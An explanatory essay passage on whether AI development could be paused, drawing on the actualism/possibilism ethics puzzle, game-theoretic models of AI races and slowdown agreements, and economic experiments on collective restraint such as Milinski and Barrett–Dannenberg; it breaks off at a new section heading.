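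A well-known puzzle in ethics has this structure. The philosopher Holly Smith devised the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it a case about a book review in 1986. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) retells their case, in which a professor is the best person to review a certain book. The best outcome is that he accepts the invitation and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. The puzzle is whether he should accept.

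Jackson and Pargetter conclude that the professor should not accept. They defend actualism, which means judging an option by what would happen if the person took it. Possibilists instead judge it by what the person could go on to do. Accepting is part of the best course open to the professor, so a possibilist concludes that he ought to accept and then write.

Actualism seems to lead to a contradiction, because Jackson and Pargetter also think that the professor ought to accept *and* write. He would then have a duty to do both and a duty not to accept. They reply that a duty to do two things together doesn't imply a duty to do either alone. Estlund, who agrees with them on this point but takes no side on actualism, compares it to steak sauce, which is good to have with a steak but not necessarily without one. In a passage from their paper that appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*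 (2009), Jackson and Pargetter add that the professor can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, accepting would lead to a review, so his reason for declining would no longer hold.

Possibilists object that actualism lets the professor escape a duty just because he would neglect it. An AI company could likewise argue that it needn't join a pause because it would cheat. But possibilism also has an awkward result, since a professor who acts on his duty to accept, and then doesn't write, brings about the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives two possibilist replies. One is that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and also a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write. The other is that good advice can be false. A friend who knows the professor well should tell him to decline,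 even though his real duty is to accept. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Nobody should tell the child to turn right, even if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right.

So both sides can agree that you shouldn't advise the best course if you are sure the person won't carry it through. They still disagree about what the professor ought to do, and so about whether he does wrong by declining.

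This disagreement concerns only an agent's own later choices. Suppose the American government would keep to a pause but expects China's government to break it. A possibilist and an actualist in Washington would both treat China's conduct as a fact to plan around, because both are asking what the United States should do. The professor's problem arises only for a government or company that expects to give way itself, perhaps when investors or voters lose patience. Much of the difficulty is that separate parties don't trust each other, which "humans can't restrain themselves" obscures by describing the world as one weak-willed person.

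### When calling a pause is worth the risk

Suppose a government can either call a pause or put the same effort into oversight, which means testing and monitoring models while development continues. On an invented scale, a pause that everyone keeps is worth 10, a broken pause is worth −5, and oversight is worth 4. If p is the chance that the pause is kept, calling it is worth on average:

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

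This is more than 4 only if p is greater than 0.6. At a 50% chance the pause is worth 2.5, so oversight is better. At 80% it is worth 7.

| Assumption | Chance of being kept that makes a pause the better choice |
|---|---|
| The values above | More than 60% |
| A broken pause does no harm (0) | More than 40% |
| A broken pause does great harm (−20) | More than 80% |
| Oversight has only a 50% chance of being carried out, and is otherwise worth nothing | More than 47% |

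The last row is included because oversight also depends on people keeping their word. Anyone who doubts that governments would enforce a pause has reason to ask whether they would enforce tests and inspections against the same companies. The harm from a broken pause matters as much as the chance that someone breaks it, and that harm depends on the pause's design. A pause that ends openly as soon as somebody breaks it does less damage than one that the honest parties keep observing for a year without knowing it has been broken.

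The government may also be able to raise the odds. At a 40% chance, the pause is worth 1 and oversight is the better choice. If the government could first spend 1 unit on ways of checking compliance, and this raised the chance to 80%, the pause would be worth 6 after that expense, which is better than oversight. Gilabert recommends this kind of preparation in a case about Celeste, a talented party leader who could do more for justice than her successor but is likely to become corrupt. Stepping down may be right for now, but Celeste should also work to change the party's rules so that corruption is less tempting.

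### The argument from inevitability

In the influential essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts argued against dismissing restraint in advance. Grace had noticed that people who feared extinction from AI would try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. Grace called this a "can't do attitude" and wanted people to hold both projects to the same standard. Grace was tentative about whether to slow AI down, but firm that people should consider it.

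Grace's reply to technological determinism is that the world leaves most possible technologies unbuilt, including some valuable ones. For example, countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. But penicillin was neglected rather than deliberately held back, and AI is unlikely to be neglected now that it is, as Axios puts it, the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Cloning is a better example, but no company had built its whole business on it. These cases show that people don't build everything they can, but not that they would stop building something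 this profitable.

Grace also thinks that coordination can require less than a world treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, and this takes no agreement because people can see that it is bad for them. If AI were very likely to kill its makers, good information might likewise be enough to stop them from building it. They would have to believe it, though, and Grace admits that few people are so pessimistic. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories could produce a decent slowdown, but has little evidence for this. Grace adds that the obstacles to a slowdown depend on who "we" are. If the United States would slow down but for its fear of China, then China is in an excellent position to propose a slowdown.

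The essay implies, without quite stating it, that belief in inevitability can make itself true. In one of its games, two developers each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each of them 10. If they survive, a developer who built alone takes 10 from the other. The average results for a developer are:

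| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each developer does best by doing what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. With these numbers, a developer should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will. So two developers who would both rather hold back will both build if each expects the other to, and each will then think its pessimism was justified.

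But this happens only when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%, if the other numbers stay the same. Below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other developer does, so changing anyone's expectations would achieve nothing. Above 90%, building is never the better choice. Grace says that the payoffs are made up, and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If each developer loses 100 from destruction instead of 10, expectations matter at any risk from about 8% to 90%. So developers who think the risk is 1% may race even if they trust each other completely, while those who think it is 20% could be racing only because they expect everyone else to.

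Outside such games, the evidence is mixed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that belief in AI's power to transform society is itself a source of pressure to develop it first. In ThePrint, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston criticises the advice to learn to use AI or be left behind, calling it the latest version of an old belief that innovations cannot be stopped once people start work on them. People who hold this belief have little reason to look for a way to stop.

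Yet pessimism doesn't always make people give up. The signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec mostly doubted a pause would happen but signed anyway, and in *Pacing the Frontier*, employees responded to competitive pressure by asking for international action. The belief that one company can't safely stop alone may be correct, and it can motivate people to seek an agreement. The belief that no agreement could ever work is the most likely to make itself true, because people who are sure of it won't try to negotiate one.

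## What mathematical models of an AI race predict

Suppose two parties, either companies or states, each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, and a party that pauses alone gets 0. The outcome depends on how much a party gains by racing alone.

| Payoff to a party that… | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Races (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
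| Races (stag hunt) | 3 | 2 |

If racing alone yields 5, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 4 if neither had raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the everyday version of this argument as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't."

Racing alone might be worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would risk destroying itself. A party that expects the other to pause should then pause too. If p is the chance that the other pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is better when p is more than 2/3. Joint pausing and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only its own choice.

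In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worthless unless something punishes cheating, while in the stag hunt, good evidence that the other side is pausing can be enough to persuade a side to pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Taken at face value, these answers fit a stag hunt, but they don't commit either man to pausing.

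### Repeated choices and slow detection

Rivals can also punish cheating later. Suppose the parties in the prisoner's dilemma choose again every month, and each values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now. The weight δ is low if a party is impatient or thinks the game may soon end. Both promise to pause until either one cheats, and then to race forever.

A party that keeps this promise gets 4 every month. A party that cheats gets 5 once and 2 every month after that, which is worth the same as getting 5 − 3δ every month. Cheating therefore gains nothing if δ is at least 1/3, so even quite impatient parties could keep to a pause.

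That assumes each side notices cheating within a month. If detection takes six months, the cheating side collects 5 in each of those months before the punishment begins, and the steady equivalent rises to 5 − 3δ⁶. The minimum δ is then 0.83, or 0.91 if detection takes a year.

A pause is even harder to sustain if one party can win the race for good, because the winner never faces the punishment. Suppose a month of secret racing has a chance w of winning outright, after which the winner gets 5 every month. If the other side notices after one month, a pause holds only if δ(1 − w) is at least 1/3. At w = 1/2, δ must be at least 2/3. If w is above 2/3, even a party that cared about the distant future as much as the present (δ = 1) would cheat. Much of the disagreement about whether a pause could last is therefore about whether a short lead in AI would be permanent.

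### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would be if nothing restrained them. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Going from complete safety to no precautions therefore helps a team as much as one more unit of capability. When µ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking.

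The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a chance of 1/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

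s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, teams take every precaution. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

In the second version, each team knows only its own capability, so strong teams can be careful while weak ones take more risks. In the third, every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it leads the second team by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because any more caution would tempt the second team to cut safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%.

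With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, information raises the danger because teams that learn they are weak, or only just ahead, have a reason to take more risks. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

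The finding about information concerns how capable rivals are, so it isn't an argument against checking whether they are keeping an agreement. Teams in the model cannot stop or sign an agreement. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, so a team that feared extinction much more than defeat would be more careful than the model predicts.

Newer work also finds that additional competitors increase the danger. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two labs put 11%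 of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the maximum allowed. The 50% is an assumption used to set up the model, so only the other figures are predictions. These results suggest that a pause would be easier to arrange among two or three companies than among five.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory instead. Its players tend to copy others who are doing well, and occasionally try something at random, rather than calculating the best strategy. They race in pairs, and each is always safe, always unsafe, or safe until its opponent is unsafe. Unsafe players work s times as fast as safe ones, but have a chance p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

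Unsafe players reach the final prize s times as fast as safe players but keep it with probability 1 − p. When the prize is large and close, everyone is better off if all players are safe than if all are unsafe, provided that s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p must be greater than 1 − 1/s.

The second is about which behaviour spreads. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, and this extra incentive means safety spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

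If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, players would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads, so regulation helps. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33%, forcing everyone to be safe makes the players worse off, because they give up speed to avoid a fairly small risk.

In a very long race, the benefits of each step matter more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour often spreads by itself. Regulators may even get better results by encouraging risk-taking, so a rule that helps in a short race can do harm in a long one.

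In the main model, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when all the racers share the loss, but they still measure only the racers' welfare. If a disaster would also kill people outside the race, the 33% threshold is far too high.

### Why a state that fears AI might prefer a pause

People who want the United States to race usually argue that the first country with superintelligence would dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the race would still be disastrous, even for the country winning it.

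If superintelligence could defeat any army and neutralise nuclear weapons, a rival that knew a project was building it might bomb the project's data centres first. The rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the threat, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win itself. If it didn't understand the threat, there would be no race. Katzke and Futerman think a project is very unlikely to keep its progress secret enough for the second case. If the rival expected to win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

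A decisive lead would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. If the project succeeded, the few people running it could overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0 (their table swaps these two payoffs, which contradicts their text). Holding back is the better choice if there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other state will do the same, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough.

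The threshold is that low because the model treats defeat as barely worse than a joint race. If the payoff for holding back alone were −10, a state would need to be about 58% sure that the other would also hold back. A government that believes superintelligence would bring total domination has good reason to use a payoff around −10.

The paper itself includes a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence. In this case, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. Building is therefore the smaller risk, and an agreement would change the decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

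*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for states to prefer restraint. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to win, its formulas give three outcomes:

| Harm from catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely | Outcome |
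|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Stag hunt |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both acted alike. When the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, because it has little chance of winning unless it is reckless.

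Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, but readers can check the paper's assumptions. The most questionable one is that a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with no risk. The thresholds therefore show when states would give up dangerous shortcuts, but are less informative about when they would stop altogether.

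A model from the research organisation RAND also leaves out the option of stopping. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, and lets each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. If the value of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate as the race goes on, and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

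### Models of slowdown agreements

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. In their model, each company can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. As a company's capability grows, its own profits rise at a rate α per unit of capability and its rival's fall at a rate β.

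Pacing means that both companies advance at speed g, level with safety research. Let λ be the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. The model then predicts:

| Danger | What can happen in equilibrium | Example: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; lasting pacing fails | Below 0.5 |
| λ between that and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
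| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing; all-out racing fails | Above 1 |

If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies then give up little growth by waiting for safety research, so they are willing to wait at much lower levels of danger. Safety research can therefore make a slowdown easier to agree on, as well as making AI safer.

Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to maintain. If companies can hide new models before releasing them, then in the middle range of danger they keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With a discount rate of 3 and the example's other values, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Above the range's upper limit, companies keep pacing however long the delay, because racing no longer benefits a company even when its rival is pacing.

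*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause for 36 months. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far ahead the leader is. On Gan's scale, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, getting away with cheating 3.2, and a race 1. If one country catches the other cheating in time, they race. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5.

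The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect a secret project. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a project that starts later moves faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months it costs each country more than the country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

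The 18.9 months depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose, so it isn't a forecast. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so an agreement that limited new chips should last longer. Finally, Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation a leader that did nothing for the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first.

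Greater danger doesn't always make Gan's agreement stronger. Gan also tries the scenario's own risk figures, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart its programme after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to retaliate isn't believable. The threat works after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race survivable enough, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. Gan's agreement needs a believable punishment because Gan assumes that cheating remains tempting, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* great danger removes the wish to cheat.

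Gan also compares joint restraint with restraint by the leader alone. If the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety while the follower races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. But the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for longer, and some rules that only slow the leader backfire. A limit on the leader's monthly risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when both have very dangerous systems.

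All these percentages assume that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Under that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 79% if the assumption is dropped, because the follower then finishes its own dangerous project after the pause. The assumption affects the result far more than the length of the pause does, and nothing in the model shows whether anyone could end the danger this way.

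### What the models can't show about leaders

A model can show what a leader with certain beliefs and aims should do, but not that any actual leader has them. Gan writes that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. Nor does any evidence guide the value of 10 for joint restraint in *The Manhattan Trap* or the values for enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Even correct payoffs are often not enough to predict the outcome. In a stag hunt, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, and a speech or a leaked memo can change those expectations.

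*Racing to Ruin* models two companies, each of which suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the companies race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and when it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can at first make things worse when trust is moderate, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. The model doesn't measure how much Washington and Beijing, or OpenAI and Anthropic, trust each other.

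States and companies aren't single decision-makers either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists this among its limitations, and notes that an American governing party facing an election every four years may make short-term choices that are bad for the country. A company's chief executive may want to pause while its investors don't. People also don't always behave as equilibrium predicts, and experiments can test this.

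Leaders would race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt where each distrusted the other, or if they thought AI was safe, so watching them race doesn't settle which model is right. Their response to a serious offer of a joint pause with inspections would be better evidence.

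## What experiments and simulation games show about collective restraint

Most models of a race assume that people do whatever benefits them most. Experimenters have tested that assumption with groups of volunteers who play for money. Everyone in a group does well if all hold back, but each member is tempted not to, and the experimenters vary the rules to see what makes restraint more common. Only a little of this work is about AI, and much of it was designed with climate change in mind.

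### Paying to avert a probable loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which students had to give up money together to avoid a likely disaster. The students played in 30 groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a group fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

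| Chance of loss if the fund fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Kept by a student who pays a fair share (€20) in a group that succeeds | Kept on average by a student who pays nothing in a group that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At 10%, students who paid nothing could expect to end up richer than students in a successful group, so the failures there aren't evidence of weak will. The failures at 90% are more troubling, because half of the groups missed the target even though reaching it would have left members far better off than giving up.

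These students also knew the odds, whereas people who could pause AI development disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten or more. Some of them think they are in the top row of the table and others in the bottom row.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know this. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but these pledges weren't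 binding.

In one experiment, groups of students could avoid a loss by buying enough chips between them. When they knew that they needed 150 chips and how large the loss would be, eight out of ten groups avoided it. When they knew the number of chips but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. In the other 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the number needed, anywhere from 100 to 200, after everyone had bought their chips. None of those groups avoided the loss, and 16 had no chance of doing so because they had bought fewer than 100 chips.

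The students in these 20 groups proposed ambitious targets. In the ten groups where only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed a target of 166 chips on average and pledged about 158, but bought only 77. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

The difference comes from what a student gains by buying one chip fewer. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else buys 15. A student who skips one expensive chip saves €1 but causes a €15 loss. If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group must buy 200 chips to be safe. Skipping one then raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the student €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 that the chip would have paid. The student comes out €0.80 ahead, while the other nine lose €1.80 between them. Every student has the same reason to skip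 one chip and then more.

By the same arithmetic, restraint should break down once the range of possible thresholds exceeds about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with narrower ranges.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
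|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows, and it fits the prediction well. In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group failed.

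This matters for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous. A company deciding whether to train a slightly stronger model is much like a student deciding whether to hold back one more chip, since the company gets a certain benefit while everyone shares a small added danger. Better tests for dangerous abilities would help, but perhaps only if they were very precise. In the experiment, narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 led more students to keep their pledges but did not save a single group. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signs of a threshold may arrive too late to act on.

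The size of the loss also matters. In the model, full cooperation could hold even with the widest range if each student stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15. That version of the game is a stag hunt, in which a group would still fail if its members expected each other to give nothing. Leaders who think advanced AI could kill everyone, themselves included, therefore have a much stronger reason to hold back under uncertainty than leaders who expect a damaging accident. But the students all accepted that a threshold existed, which some people who build AI doubt.

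Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should change countries' incentives rather than rely on fear of crossing a threshold. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. If a country loses more from those restrictions than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. An AI agreement could similarly restrict access to advanced chips for countries that stay out.

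### Votes and penalties

In the climate games, players who hold back protect themselves along with everyone else. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which restraint helped only people who played later. Five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next five players; otherwise it stayed empty for good. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

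Purely selfish players would have taken 20 each, but 68% took 10 or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group were still full. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players had emptied the pool.

The researchers then ran another 20 pools in which the five players voted on how much each should take. Everyone received the median, or middle, amount. All 20 pools survived to the end of the games.

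A rough calculation shows why voting made such a difference. Suppose each player wants either 10 units or 20, and 68% want 10. If everyone chooses alone, the pool survives only if all five want 10, which has a probability of about 15%. If they vote, only three need to want 10, and the probability rises to 81%. Voting also seems to have reassured people who feared that others would empty the pool anyway, since the share of players who asked for 10 units or fewer rose to 88%.

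Voting reliably protected the pool only when it bound everyone. In a further test, a vote among three players bound only those three, while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. After 15 successive groups, 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5% survived when it bound three.

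A national law that covers every AI developer is like the full vote. A voluntary pact among three of the five leading companies is closer to the partial vote, even if most people at all five would prefer to hold back. An international pause is harder to arrange than a national one because no world body can hold the United States or China to a majority decision.

Groups without a higher authority can sometimes enforce their own rules. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner point out that people who share fisheries, forests and grazing land often make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. In their laboratory version, players shared a resource that paid less the more heavily the group used it. Some groups could only talk, some could only pay to fine one another, and some could do both. Talking helped, especially when players could do it repeatedly.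 Fines without discussion achieved little because players spent most of the gain on punishing one another. Groups that discussed a plan and agreed to enforce it with fines did best.

Ostrom's experiments are encouraging for a small group of AI powers that could inspect and penalise one another. But her players could see how heavily the group was using the resource, while a government might not detect a secret training run until it was too late to respond.

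### How far student groups resemble governments

One objection to all these experiments is that students with €15 at stake may not behave like presidents or chief executives. The EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* reports that Barrett and Dannenberg accept that real negotiations are more complicated than their game but think the basic incentive problem is the same. That is reasonable for the arithmetic of skipping one more chip, which doesn't depend on who is playing, but less so for the success rates. Eight groups out of ten avoiding a loss in Magdeburg doesn't mean that governments would have an 80% chance of reaching an agreement.

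Governments have some advantages over the students, who made one set of pledges and one purchase without knowing who else was in their group. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another's facilities, and offer trade or security in return for restraint. But they also have to deal with voters, lobbyists and armed forces that may want different things. And while the students were equals, the United States and China differ in computing power, and each may think it can win.

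The comparisons between rules are more informative than the success rates. In each study, researchers drew people from a similar pool and changed what participants knew or how they made decisions. The results ranged from nearly complete success to complete failure. This range fits better with the claim that incentives and institutions are the main obstacle to restraint than with the idea that human nature makes it impossible, which is hard to defend when students who behaved responsibly under one rule would probably have behaved much less responsibly under another.

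### An experiment with a technology race

Paying into a fund is still quite different from racing a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closer to the situation of AI companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han was also lead author of the evolutionary race model in *To regulate or not*. The researchers paired people online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately, whatever their rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

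The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or half of it in a tie. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

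The researchers analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people. The last two columns below are calculated from the rules, assuming a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Average earnings per player if both were always unsafe | Earnings per player if both were always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | £1.22 | £1.18 |
| 60% | 56% | £0.54 | £1.18 |
| 90% | 56% | £0.14 | £1.18 |

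When the maximum risk was 10%, two reckless players would have done slightly better than two careful ones, so unsafe development was a reasonable choice. At 90%, two reckless players would have done much worse, yet people still chose unsafe development more than half the time. They had an incentive to do so, because a player whose rival was always safe could win the whole prize with one unsafe round out of nine, at only a 10% chance of a setback.

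People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that they would be. The researchers also did not find the link they had expected between liking gambling and taking more risks in the race. They added the 10% version after seeing how the first players behaved.

The rival's previous choice did seem to matter. In one exploratory analysis, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, though this can't show that one player's choice caused the other's. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

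The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still, and the experiment doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though it may. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead if both had been safe in the previous round. But if a player had just been unsafe, the leaders were estimated to take more risks.

The setup also leaves out much of what makes a pause attractive or difficult. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The players couldn't talk, make an agreement or stop, so the experiment tests how people behave when they have to race. Raising the danger from 60% to 90% had no visible effect on their behaviour, which is the most useful finding for a pause. It suggests that warnings about risk might not slow companies much while their rivals keep going. The Future of Life Institute,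 which campaigns for a pause, helped to fund the work, although the failed predictions suggest that the researchers didn't tailor the results to suit the institute.

### What experts do in role-playing games

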